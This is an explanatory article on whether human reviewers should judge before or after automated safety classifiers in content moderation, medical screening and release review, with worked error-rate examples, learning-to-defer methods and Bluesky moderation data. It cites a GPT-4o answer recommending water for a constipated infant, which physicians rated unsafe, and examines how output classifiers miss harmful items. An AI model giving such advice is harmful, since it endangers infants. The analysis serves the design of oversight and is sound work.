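# Human judgment before or after automated filters in moderation and release review

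## The two checks and the ways to order them

Organisations that handle large numbers of posts, chatbot answers, medical scans or software changes often put each item through two checks, one by a classifier and one by a human reviewer. A classifier is a program that scores an item for some property, such as harmfulness, and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Either check can come first, and the reviewer may or may not know the classifier's verdict while judging. These choices affect how many harmful items get through, how much people have to read, and whether the human verdict adds anything to the automated one.

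### One answer, four arrangements

In late 2024 researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what to do about a constipated child. It suggested giving a baby more fluids, such as water or a little diluted fruit juice. The physician who read the answer objected that infants under six months should not have water, and gave the infant's death as the worst possible outcome. The same advice would be unremarkable for a four-year-old. The answer was one of 888 from four chatbots that physicians graded for *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025). They rated 5% of the answers from the safest chatbot unsafe and about 13% of those from the two worst. All the chatbots were 2024 models that newer ones have since replaced.

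Suppose a company runs a health chatbot with both checks. Its classifier scores the water answer at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company has set the threshold at 0.50.

If the company filters first, the classifier runs on every answer and the reviewer reads only what it flags. At 0.40 the water answer isn't flagged, so it goes to the parent without review, even though a paediatric nurse on the review team might have caught it in seconds.

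If the company works human-first, the reviewer judges every answer before the classifier runs. The nurse would stop the water answer. A tired or less knowledgeable colleague would pass it, and so would the classifier, because the answer still scores 0.40. A second check of this kind helps only when the first check makes a mistake that the second does not.

A human-first process can also ask for a provisional judgment, a recorded verdict that the reviewer may revise. The nurse reads the answer and enters "unsafe". The score appears only after that, with no flag beside it, and she can keep her verdict or change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this design with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. They compared this "two-step workflow" with a "one-step workflow", in which the image and the program's output appeared together. Both verdicts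 are recorded in the two-step design, so the company can count how often reviewers changed their verdicts after seeing the score.

Finally, the company can collect the two verdicts independently and send disagreements to a third person. The nurse marks the water answer unsafe and the classifier does not flag it, so a senior clinician decides. If the nurse had also missed the danger, the verdicts would have agreed and the clinician would never have received the answer.

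### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score like 0.40 can come from a language model. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, for example, reads a prompt or a response and writes whether it is safe or unsafe. To get a score, Meta uses the probability of the first piece of text the model generates as the probability of "unsafe".

Someone has to choose the threshold separately. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.50 sends both to the spam folder, while one of 0.95 sends only the first. A threshold of 0.50 is a poor choice when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when spam is very rare.

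The choice of cutoff can greatly change a headline figure. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used a language model to score 15,555 real health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan on a scale from 1 to 7, with low scores for risky advice. They counted scores of 3 and below as high-risk, a cutoff they describe as their own convention. By that measure, 20.6% to 26.3% of conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. Counting only scores of 1 would have given 4.4% to 6.0%.

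Once a threshold is set, every item falls into one of four groups. The table illustrates this with 1,000 hypothetical answers, 100 of them dangerous. It uses the English-language error rates for Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, a later model in the same family, which flags 69% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones. Those rates are averages over thirteen kinds of harm on Meta's own test set, so the table is not a forecast for medical advice.

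| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 69 | 99 | 168 |
| Not flagged | 31 | 801 | 832 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- A **false positive** is a harmless item that the classifier flags. There are 99.
- A **false negative** is a harmful item that it does not flag. There are 31, and the water answer is one of them.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly harmful items that a check flags: 69 of 100, or 69%. Many machine-learning papers call it recall.
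- **Specificity** is the share of truly harmless items that a check lets through: 801 of 900, or 89%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of harmful items in the set being judged: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch the water answer, but it would also flag more harmless answers.

The prevalence of dangerous answers is 10% across the whole set, 41% among the flagged answers (69 of 168) and just under 4% among the rest (31 of 832). A reviewer working filter-first therefore sees a much higher share of dangerous answers than one who reads everything. Overall prevalence also affects how likely a flagged answer is to be dangerous. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were dangerous, the same classifier would flag about 7 of them along with 109 harmless ones, and a reviewer would open sixteen or seventeen flagged answers to find each dangerous one.

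Low prevalence also makes accuracy misleading. In the X-ray study by Fogliato and colleagues, 91 of the 1,320 findings the radiologists had to judge (about 7%) were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time, with a sensitivity of zero.

These measures also apply to people. A reviewer who stops 90 of the 100 dangerous answers and 45 of the 900 harmless ones has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. How the errors of the two checks combine depends on the rule for blocking an item and on whether both checks tend to fail on the same items.

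Someone who reads only flagged items can find false positives but not false negatives. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked their own scores, one of them found a concrete fault in each of 128 conversations that the model had labelled high-risk. This result supports the flags, but they point out that it doesn't show how many risky answers the model had scored as safe.

### Selection and disclosure

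The four arrangements differ in two respects that are easy to confuse. The order of selection refers to which check determines what reaches the other. The order of disclosure refers to whether the reviewer learns the classifier's verdict before or after forming a judgment.

The reviewer's workload depends mainly on whether the filter selects what the reviewer reads. With the numbers above, a filter-first reviewer reads 168 answers, while the reviewer in each of the other three arrangements reads all 1,000. When the reviewer and the classifier give independent verdicts, the third person also has to review the answers they disagree on. If the reviewer never erred, the third person would review all 130 answers the classifier got wrong.

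Disclosure changes what the reviewer knows while reading the items, without changing which items are in the pile. Much of the experimental literature covers only disclosure, and its terms can mislead. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI-first" for a workflow in which people get the program's recommendation and then decide whether to accept it. That definition doesn't involve the program filtering items out. The options for disclosure also go beyond before and after. The paper lists designs that show the recommendation only on request, after a 30-second wait, or once the person has given a first answer, and one that shows the program's explanation but never its recommendation.

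Because the two orders are separate, a designer can combine them freely:

| | Reviewer knows the verdict while judging | Reviewer judges blind |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier selects the items | Queue of flagged answers with scores on screen | Flagged answers mixed with unflagged ones, scores hidden |
| Reviewer gets every item | One-step workflow | Provisional judgment, or independent verdicts |

People tend to overlook the top right cell. A pipeline can be filter-first in selection and still get a blind judgment, meaning one made without knowledge of the classifier's verdict. Hiding the score is not enough, because a reviewer who knows that the queue holds only flagged answers can infer the verdict. The company can prevent this by mixing in answers that the classifier let through. If it adds 168 unflagged answers, drawn at random, to the 168 flagged ones, an answer's presence in the queue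 no longer shows whether it was flagged. This doubles the reviewer's reading, but the company would also expect to find about six dangerous answers that the classifier had missed.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did something similar when they tested a classifier that sorts health conversations by topic. They used the classifier's labels to draw a sample of 100 messages spread across topics, and one of them then labelled each message blind, without seeing the classifier's label. The two sets of labels matched for 82 messages.

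### Who decides what counts as harmful

The classifier is consistent in that it applies the same threshold to every score. But like the reviewer, it is not purely objective, because people wrote the policy behind it and many of the labels it learned from.

Llama Guard 4's policy has a category called Specialized Advice, which covers responses that contain specialized financial, medical or legal advice or that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. Read literally, the category includes both the water answer and a correct answer about an infant's fever. A company that wants to stop only dangerous advice would count a flag on the fever answer as a false positive, but the flag would be correct under Meta's policy. In its notes on Llama Guard 3, Meta concedes that comparing such classifiers "is not straightforward" because each follows its own policy.

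*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) also criticizes the field as a whole because developers typically train and test a safety classifier under one fixed definition of harm and don't learn how it performs under another. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier built to avoid this problem by letting operators change the active rules to suit a product or region. With such a classifier, an answer that passed last week can fail this week because someone edited the rules.

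The labels are also inconsistent. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a middle category, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. Strict mode treats controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. The report uses the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale to 100. On prompts from Aegis, a public test set, the largest version scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On prompts from an OpenAI test set, loose mode does better, scoring 81.3 against 68.8 for strict mode. The most natural explanation is that the people who labelled the two sets had different standards for what counts as unsafe, in which case no single setting could match both.

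Even the mix of training examples moves the line. Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model more permissive, so that some borderline items went from unsafe to safe. (Elsewhere the report pairs extra safe examples with the stricter model, so the direction of the effect is less certain than its existence.)

Human reviewers can follow a written policy much like a classifier's instead of relying on intuition. Draelos and colleagues gave their physicians written definitions of "acceptable" and "problematic", five tags for specific faults, and examples of each. "Unsafe", for instance, meant that some element of the answer could harm a patient if the patient or a caregiver acted on it. Two physicians could still disagree, and the study cannot show how often they would have because only one physician read each answer.

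Experts who judge the same item can differ widely. For the X-ray study, 10 to 13 radiologists had independently labelled each image from a fixed list of 33 findings. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though Fogliato and colleagues had deliberately picked images that divided the experts. The study then counted a finding as truly present if at least half of the radiologists had marked it. The definitions of sensitivity and specificity refer to what is "truly" the case, which is often decided by a vote like this.

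Both checks also depend on the information available to them. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their scoring model a profile built from the user's earlier conversations, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations it had rated safe were now rated unsafe for that user. Likewise, without the child's age, both a person and a program would have to guess whether the water answer is safe.

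### Anchoring and automation bias

Two effects from psychology explain why disclosure might matter even when every reviewer reads the same items.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to move towards a value they saw earlier. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1974 by showing that even an irrelevant starting value had this effect.

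Automation bias is following a machine's verdict when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person adopts a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

A reviewer who sees 0.40 before reading the water answer may start from "probably fine" and adjust too little. That would be anchoring, and it could happen as easily with an accurate score as with a wrong one. A reviewer who knows that young infants should not have water, but reads the advice and passes it because there is no flag, has shown automation bias by omission. Hiding the score removes both risks, but the reviewer also loses the classifier's help on answers where the classifier is right and the reviewer is wrong. Researchers call accepting an automated system's wrong advice over-reliance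 and rejecting its correct advice under-reliance. Changing what reviewers see to reduce one may increase the other. Experiments do not all agree on how large these effects are.

The same choices come up in three settings with different constraints. In moderation queues, people review posts or model answers, but there are usually far too many to read them all. In medical screening, a program and a clinician examine the same scans, most of which show no disease. In release decisions, automated tests and human reviewers assess a code change, a product or a new model before it goes out, and there are often few enough items for a person to look at each one.

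## How order changes errors and workload when the checks are independent

A company with two verdicts on every item needs a rule for combining them. Block-if-both blocks an item only when the classifier and the reviewer both flag it, while block-if-either blocks it when at least one of them does. If a reviewer checks a queue of flagged answers and can release them, the rule is block-if-both, because an answer stays blocked only if the reviewer agrees with the classifier. If the nurse can block the water answer on her own, and the classifier can still block it after she passes it, the rule is block-if-either.

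### The two rules in numbers

Write Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, with C for the classifier and R for the reviewer. If the two checks make their errors independently of each other, the combined rates are:

| Rule | Combined sensitivity | Combined specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Block-if-both | Se_C × Se_R | 1 − (1 − Sp_C) × (1 − Sp_R) |
| Block-if-either | 1 − (1 − Se_C) × (1 − Se_R) | Sp_C × Sp_R |

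Under block-if-both, the system blocks a harmful item only if both checks catch it, so the system's sensitivity is the product of the two checks' sensitivities. It blocks a harmless item only if both checks wrongly flag it. Under block-if-either, an item, harmful or harmless, gets through only if both checks pass it.

These formulas come from diagnostic testing, where the vocabulary can confuse the decision rule with the order of the tests. *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection*, a study of dairy herds, uses "serial" for block-if-both and "parallel" for block-if-either. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) instead use "serial testing" to mean giving the later test only to people with a particular result on the earlier one. They call block-if-both "believe the negative" and block-if-either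 "believe the positive".

Suppose a company checks 100,000 chatbot outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%.

| | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs blocked | Outputs read, filter-first | Outputs read, human-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 4,950 | – | – |
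| Reviewer alone | 800 | 1,980 | – | 100,000 |
| Block-if-both | 720 | 99 | 5,850 | 100,000 |
| Block-if-either | 980 | 6,831 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

If each check gives the same verdict whether it runs first or second, the order doesn't change how many harmful and harmless outputs are blocked. The final decision on an output depends only on the two verdicts and a fixed rule for combining them. Running one check first only lets the company skip the other when the first verdict already settles the decision.

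Under block-if-both, the company will release anything the classifier passes, so the reviewer only has to read the 5,850 flagged outputs (900 harmful and 4,950 harmless). Under block-if-either, the company will block anything the classifier flags, so the reviewer has to read the other 94,150. At 30 seconds an output, reading takes about 49 hours under block-if-both and 785 under block-if-either, compared with 833 for reading everything.

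Running the filter first saves 94% of the reading if reviewers skip the unflagged outputs, but only 6% if they skip the flagged ones, because most outputs are harmless and most harmless outputs get no flag.

Under block-if-both, putting the human first also saves work, because the classifier would need to run only on the 2,780 outputs the reviewer had flagged. But this saves little when a classifier run costs far less than a human reading. Public health programmes follow the same logic. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes the usual sequence, in HIV testing for example, as a highly sensitive test for everyone followed by a highly specific one for those who test positive. The second test can be expensive because few people take it.

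Under block-if-both, human reviewers read 5,850 outputs and release 4,851 harmless ones that the classifier alone would have blocked, but also 180 harmful ones that it had caught. Under block-if-either, they read 94,150 outputs and block 80 harmful ones that the classifier missed, or one for every 1,177 readings, along with another 1,881 harmless ones.

A company that changes the blocking rule along with the order can easily credit the order with the result. If it replaces its queue of flagged outputs with a human-first process in which either check can block, it would catch 980 harmful outputs instead of 720. All of that gain comes from the rule, because a filter-first process in which either check can block would also catch 980, and reviewers would read slightly less.

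### When both checks miss the same items

This section has used "independent" in two senses. The order of the checks doesn't change the decisions as long as neither check influences the other's verdict. The multiplication formulas also require that the two checks tend to fail on different items. A reviewer who never sees the classifier's verdict can still miss the same outputs the classifier misses.

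Statisticians handle this by adding a covariance, a number that measures how much more often the checks agree on harmful items than chance would produce. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the adjusted formulas:

- block-if-both sensitivity = Se_C × Se_R + covariance
- block-if-either sensitivity = 1 − [(1 − Se_C) × (1 − Se_R) + covariance]

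With a covariance of 0.04, the 1,000 harmful outputs divide up differently:

| | Independent errors | Covariance of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks catch it | 720 | 760 |
| Only the classifier catches it | 180 | 140 |
| Only the reviewer catches it | 80 | 40 |
| Neither catches it | 20 | 60 |

Block-if-either now catches 940 harmful outputs instead of 980, so three times as many escape. Block-if-both catches 760 instead of 720, because the reviewer overturns fewer of the classifier's correct flags.

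A covariance of 0.04 is half the largest possible value, which is the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product (0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08). *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the midpoint between zero and this maximum to represent moderate dependence. At 0.08, the reviewer would catch nothing that the classifier had missed, so block-if-either would catch no more harmful outputs than the classifier alone.

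*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that under positive dependence the second test becomes more sensitive among the first test's positives and less sensitive among its negatives. In the example, the reviewer has an overall sensitivity of 80%, but catches 84% of the harmful outputs that the classifier flagged (760 of 900) and only 40% of those it missed (40 of 100). A reviewer with a sensitivity of only 70% but independent errors would catch 70 of those 100 misses, and would therefore be the better second check under block-if-either.

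False alarms can also be positively correlated, which increases wrongful blocks under block-if-both and reduces them under block-if-either. If the covariance on harmless outputs is also at the midpoint of its range (0.0095), block-if-both wrongly blocks about 1,040 of them instead of 99, and block-if-either wrongly blocks about 5,890 instead of 6,831.

Fanshawe and colleagues use data on a stool test for bowel cancer, which patients took twice, to show how far the independence assumption can mislead. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors were independent, referring anyone with at least one positive result should have raised the sensitivity from 90% to 99%. It stayed at 90% because the repeat test missed the same patient. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, and repeating one test is close to the worst case for shared errors. But the specificity also differed from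 the prediction, at 86.4% rather than 81.1% among the 1,299 patients without cancer.

A classifier and a person are less alike than two runs of one test, but they often share training material. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe platforms where reviewers' decisions become the labels that train the classifier. If reviewers habitually overlook a coded insult, the classifier learns that posts containing it are acceptable. Ambiguity can also lead both checks to err, as when a post is sarcastic or a detail is missing, such as the child's age in the water example.

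One check can also be more likely to be right when the other is wrong. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two Covid tests, one for the virus and one for antibodies. The antibodies may take weeks to appear, and the virus may be gone by then, so one test tends to be positive when the other is negative. In the 100,000-output example, the strongest possible dependence of this kind would let block-if-either catch all 1,000 harmful outputs. This is a reason to choose a second check that uses different information, such as a reviewer who can see the whole conversation when the classifier scores one answer at a time.

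### Three bands and two thresholds

A system with a single threshold handles an output that barely exceeds it the same way as one that is almost certainly harmful. Many platforms use two thresholds instead. They automatically release outputs that score below the lower one and block those that score above the higher one, and they send the rest to reviewers. Fanshawe and colleagues list the medical equivalent as "believe the extreme", where only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test.

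Suppose 500 of the 5,850 flagged outputs have very high scores, and 450 of these are harmful. If the company blocks those 500 automatically and sends the other 5,350 to the reviewer, it catches 810 harmful outputs (450 plus 80% of the remaining 450) and blocks 148 harmless ones. Block-if-both caught 720 harmful outputs and blocked 99 harmless ones. The company catches more because the reviewer can no longer release any of the 450 by mistake, and the reviewer has 500 fewer outputs to read. The gain in harmful outputs caught would be smaller if reviewers rarely miss such obvious cases, which seems likely.

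Costs determine where the thresholds should go. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful given its score. (A raw score of 0.40 does not mean a 40% chance of harm, so the company first has to check how often outputs with each score turn out to be harmful.) Say that releasing a harmful output costs 100 units, blocking a harmless one costs 10, and a reading costs 0.5. If the reviewer never errs, the average costs are:

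- automatic release: 100 × p
- automatic block: 10 × (1 − p)
- human review: 0.5

Review costs less than release when p is above 0.005 and less than blocking when p is below 0.95. In general, the lower threshold is the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a harmful release, and the upper threshold is 1 minus the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a wrongful block. More expensive reviewers narrow the range between the thresholds from both ends, and more serious harms reduce the lower threshold.

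The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that the reviewer is perfect. The reviewer in the running example misses 20% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, so review costs 0.5 + 20p + 0.2 × (1 − p). The lower threshold rises slightly, to about 0.009, while the higher one falls from 0.95 to about 0.31. At even odds of harm, an automatic block costs 5 units on average and a review costs 10.6, because the reviewer would release one in five harmful outputs at 100 units each. A company that sends every uncertain output to this reviewer would therefore pay to review outputs like these and make worse decisions than if it blocked them automatically.

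Fixed thresholds are also a problem because the numbers of borderline posts and available reviewers vary. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. When borderline posts surge, the queue grows and harmful posts stay up while they wait for review. In quiet periods, reviewers have time to check posts outside the band, but the system never sends them any. *QUEST* (2021) approached this by simulating moderation queues under different thresholds, since the best use of reviewers depended on the settings for every market and queue.

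Lykouris and Weng propose dropping the fixed band. Their algorithm sends a post to a reviewer when the expected loss from leaving it to the classifier outweighs the delay that review would add, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. It also accounts for how much posts of the same type vary in harm. A type that looks mildly harmless on average but contains a few very harmful posts can need review more than a type whose posts are all close to the line between harmless and harmful.

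Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the same idea to answers from a language model. The system sends an answer to an expert when its accuracy at that level of confidence is below

1 − (marginal cost of review ÷ cost of a wrong answer),

where the marginal cost includes the extra waiting for everything behind it in the queue. If a wrong answer costs 10 and a review costs 1, answers less than 90% likely to be right go to the expert. Once a backlog raises the marginal cost to 3, the cutoff drops to 70%. In their tests on medical exam questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when experts cleared each question before the next arrived, and became essential when they worked more slowly than that. Both papers assume that the human is always right, the assumption that moved the higher threshold so far in the example above.

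### Learning to defer

A fallible reviewer is better at some items than others, and a threshold on the classifier's score cannot account for that. Learning to defer tries to account for it. The method grew out of a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition, which allowed a program to reject an unclear character instead of guessing. That line of work assigns a fixed penalty to declining to answer and does not model what happens afterwards. David Madras and colleagues added the human's strengths and biases to the problem in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a sound training method for it in 2020.

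Each training item has a correct label and an answer from a human. The model has one output for each label and an extra output for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct label on every item, and also raises "defer" on items that the human got right. In use, the model passes an item to the human when "defer" scores at least as high as every label. This procedure approximates the ideal rule stated in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), which is to defer when the human is at least as likely to be correct as the classifier's most likely label.

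This can route cases differently from a simple uncertainty band. Suppose a classifier is 80% sure that an answer about infant feeding is safe. If the nurse is right about such answers 95% of the time, the model should defer to the nurse. If the classifier is only 60% sure about a post in a slang that the reviewer understands half the time, the model should keep the post, even though the classifier is less sure about it. The basic version counts all errors equally, so a company that fears harmful releases more than wrongful blocks has to weight the two errors differently, as above. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) distinguishes staged training, which builds the classifier and then the deferral policy, from joint training, which builds them together.

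Recent work has focused on the human reviewers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested an algorithm on everyday images degraded with random visual noise, using three simulated experts who each knew a different set of categories. The algorithm learned to send images to the expert most likely to recognise them instead of spreading them evenly.

Mou and colleagues studied people whose accuracy changes during a session. Their model accounts for how far into the session the person is and, where available, whether recent answers were right. They simulated a moderator whose accuracy fell steadily, using 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Combined accuracy was 90.70% with standard learning to defer and 92.05% with their model. The gains ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points in an image-labelling test with three annotators' accuracy curves. When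 they replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be noise.

Those are respectable gains for a system that changes only who judges what. But the simulated moderator was as likely to be wrong about an easy tweet as a hard one, and the method has not yet been tested with working moderators. Mou and colleagues also warn that when the model estimates that a person is tiring, it takes over more cases, which reduces human oversight when the model itself might be wrong.

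### Shortlists

Sometimes an algorithm shortlists a few options from many, and a person then picks one. Donahue (2023), in a plain-language summary of her research, gives the example of a hiring manager with 500 applications and time for ten interviews. The original paper, *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023), examines when the person and algorithm together are more likely to find the best option than either would be alone.

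In the main model, the algorithm and the human each rank the options imperfectly. The probability of a ranking falls exponentially with the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order, and an accuracy parameter controls how steeply it falls. The algorithm shows its top few options, and the human picks the one they rank highest.

If the two rankings are independent and equally accurate, having the algorithm show the human exactly two options always beats either one working alone. With three options and an accuracy parameter of 1, each party gets the full order right 48% of the time. The model implies that either party alone picks the best option 66.5% of the time, and that together they pick it 69.3% of the time. The algorithm often removes an option that the human would have wrongly preferred, and the human often corrects the algorithm's first choice.

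Order affects the outcome even when neither party influences the other, because drawing up a shortlist and choosing from it are different jobs. The pair does better when the more accurate party chooses. With accuracies of 1 and 1.3, the pair selects the best option 74.3% of the time if the more accurate party makes the final choice and 71.4% if it draws up the shortlist. An algorithm that draws up the shortlist only has to include the best option, so beyond a certain point extra accuracy adds little, whereas the person choosing has to compare the shortlisted options correctly. A more accurate human can therefore benefit from a moderately worse algorithm, but a more accurate algorithm benefits from a human only if the two are almost equally accurate. Donahue draws a discouraging conclusion from this, since algorithms already outperform people in many of the settings that use them.

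Anchoring on the algorithm's ranking can wipe out the gain. Donahue and colleagues model complete anchoring as a human who treats the algorithm's order as the truth and then makes random errors around it. The pair then always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate the human and however long the shortlist, because the human adds errors but no knowledge. In the three-option case, anchoring lowers the pair's success rate from 69.3% to 55.2%. This is a harsher assumption than simple obedience, since a human who just took the algorithm's first choice would match its 66.5%. In simulations with five options and weaker anchoring, the pair could still beat either party alone if the anchoring was slight or the shortlist was short. Showing the shortlist in random order could also reduce anchoring.

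### What changes with real reviewers

Real reviewers' sensitivity and specificity change with the arrangement, although the 100,000-output example assumed they were fixed. A reviewer who sees the classifier's flag may agree with it more often than they would on their own, which raises the covariance between the checks.

The share of harmful outputs also differs between the queues. It is about 15% in the block-if-both queue, 1% when the reviewer reads everything, and roughly one in 940 when the reviewer reads only what the classifier passed. People may miss more harmful items when they are rare. Reviewers' accuracy also shifts over a working day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity of 83% in the early morning and 72% by late morning.

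If reading all 100,000 outputs reduced the reviewer's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the block-if-both rule would catch 630 harmful outputs when the human reviews first, but still catch 720 when the filter runs first.

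## How order works in content moderation

Large platforms use both orders at once. Software scans posts as they arrive, and users report posts that the software let through. For example, a platform can filter first for nudity but wait for someone to complain about an insult.

### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a photo, a large platform usually starts by comparing it with a database of banned images, such as known images of child abuse. Software turns the photo into a short code, called a hash, and looks for the same or a very similar code in the database. People judged the banned images before they were added to the database, so a match needs no new judgment.

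If nothing matches, a classifier scores the post. Depending on the score, the platform acts automatically, queues the post for reviewers or leaves it up. Users who disagree with a decision can appeal.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated part of this sequence on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. Bluesky sends images to Hive, a commercial classifier that scores each one between 0 and 1 on about a hundred visual concepts. Fixed rules called Automod then convert some of those scores into labels. For example, a score of at least 0.96 for self-harm produces a "self-harm" label. Depending on the label and the user's settings, Bluesky hides the post, covers it with a warning or shows the label beside it.

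To find out what this filter misses, Singh and colleagues took 336 images that Bluesky had labelled automatically and looked for the most similar unlabelled image to each in a sample of 40 million posts. They ran the unlabelled images through Hive and the published Automod rules, which flagged 47. Two annotators judged 36 of the other 289 unsafe. In 22 of those cases, a relevant score fell between 0.55 and the threshold. In the other 14, Hive gave a high score to a relevant concept, but Automod had no rule that used it. (The published rules date from 2024 and Bluesky may have changed them, although they did flag 311 of the 336 labelled images.)

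A platform that queued near misses for reviewers could have caught the 22 images, but not the other 14, which would never have reached the queue. The reviewers would also have had to look at every harmless near miss.

Appeals correct some of the filter's mistakes. Bluesky has a separate label for sexual themes in art, which it applied mostly after artists and other users appealed a wrong automatic label. But someone who posts a harmful photo has no reason to appeal when the filter misses it.

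### When a user reports first

In the other route, a person who sees a post reports it, a classifier may rank the report by how serious or credible it looks, and a reviewer makes the decision. Some reports come from trusted flaggers, organisations that a public authority has recognised for their expertise in finding illegal content. This route is human-first in selection because people choose which posts go to the classifier and the reviewer.

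Ranking matters because users report far more than platforms remove. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report, which lists 66.9 million user reports of hate speech and just over 2 million removed posts. Several people can report the same post, so these figures don't mean that most reports were wrong.

In January 2025 Meta moved part of its moderation from the first route to the second. It announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations, and that it would wait for a report before acting on less severe ones. This should reduce wrongful removals, but it also leaves up lesser violations that nobody reports, which may include a hateful joke in a group whose members all enjoy it.

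Bluesky offers a rough comparison of the two routes. Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 random posts from 2025 and found 27 harmful. Ten of these involved kinds of harm that Bluesky labels automatically, and it had labelled six of them. The other 17 involved kinds that depend on human moderators, who usually see only posts that have been reported or otherwise brought to their attention. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17. A service that caught one in ten such posts would still miss all 17 about a sixth of the time, so reporting may work better than this result suggests. Some of the gap is also probably because insults are harder to define than pornography.

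In a separate sample of 1,000 labelled posts, Singh and colleagues also agreed with fewer of the manual labels (75.5%) than the automatic ones (90.3%). They agreed with only 50.9% of the "rude" labels, but nearly all of those posts were replies, and the researchers read them without the conversation that Bluesky's moderators may have seen. Overall agreement was 83.7%, but the sample contained about the same number of posts for each label. Weighted by how often Bluesky applies each label, agreement would be about 95%, mainly because most of the labels are for pornography and the researchers agreed with all of those.

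### Inferring automation from delays

Bluesky publishes the labels but not how it arrived at each one. Singh and colleagues therefore used the time between a post's creation and its label as a sign of whether software or a person had acted. They collected about 10.7 million post labels from 2025.

| Label | Median delay | Middle half of delays |
|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 2.8 to 9.8 seconds |
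| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 5.7 to 19 seconds |
| Takedown | 8.5 hours | 7.3 to 9.7 hours |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 1.4 to 15.7 days |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 3.6 to 20.5 days |
| Intolerant | 13 days | 4 to 47 days |

(The paper's introduction gives a median of 7.1 seconds for porn, a discrepancy that makes no difference to the argument.)

If millions of posts are labeled within seconds of going up, software must have labeled them, since no staff could work that fast. But a long delay doesn't prove that a person spent days on the post, or that a person was involved at all. The delay is measured from when the user posts, so a moderator who settles a complaint in one minute will appear slow if the complaint arrived a week after the post. Software can also act late, for example when a platform rescans old posts.

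Half of the takedown delays fall within a window of less than two and a half hours, and the roughly 210,000 posts taken down include only about 31,000 distinct ones. A moderator may have rejected one message and had a script remove thousands of copies. Each takedown would then involve human judgment, but there would be far fewer judgments than takedowns.

If a moderator labels a post "rude" after eight days, the delay also can't show whether a user or a classifier referred the post, or whether the moderator saw a score before labeling it. Posts that a moderator read and decided to leave alone have no label, so they don't appear in the data.

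Bluesky's 2025 transparency report supports the main division. It lists "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" as manual labels. It gives manual rates of 8% for self-harm and 18% for nudity, and a small share of posts with each of those two labels waited days or weeks. It lists no manual use of the sexual art label, although that label's median delay was 10.8 days. The likely explanation is appeals, which Singh and colleagues found described in the previous year's report. The delays alone do not show whether a label came from an appeal or an ordinary review.

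### How rarity affects the reviewer

In the 100,000-output example, harm appears in about 15% of flagged outputs, 1% of all outputs and 0.1% of cleared ones. These rates matter because people miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare.

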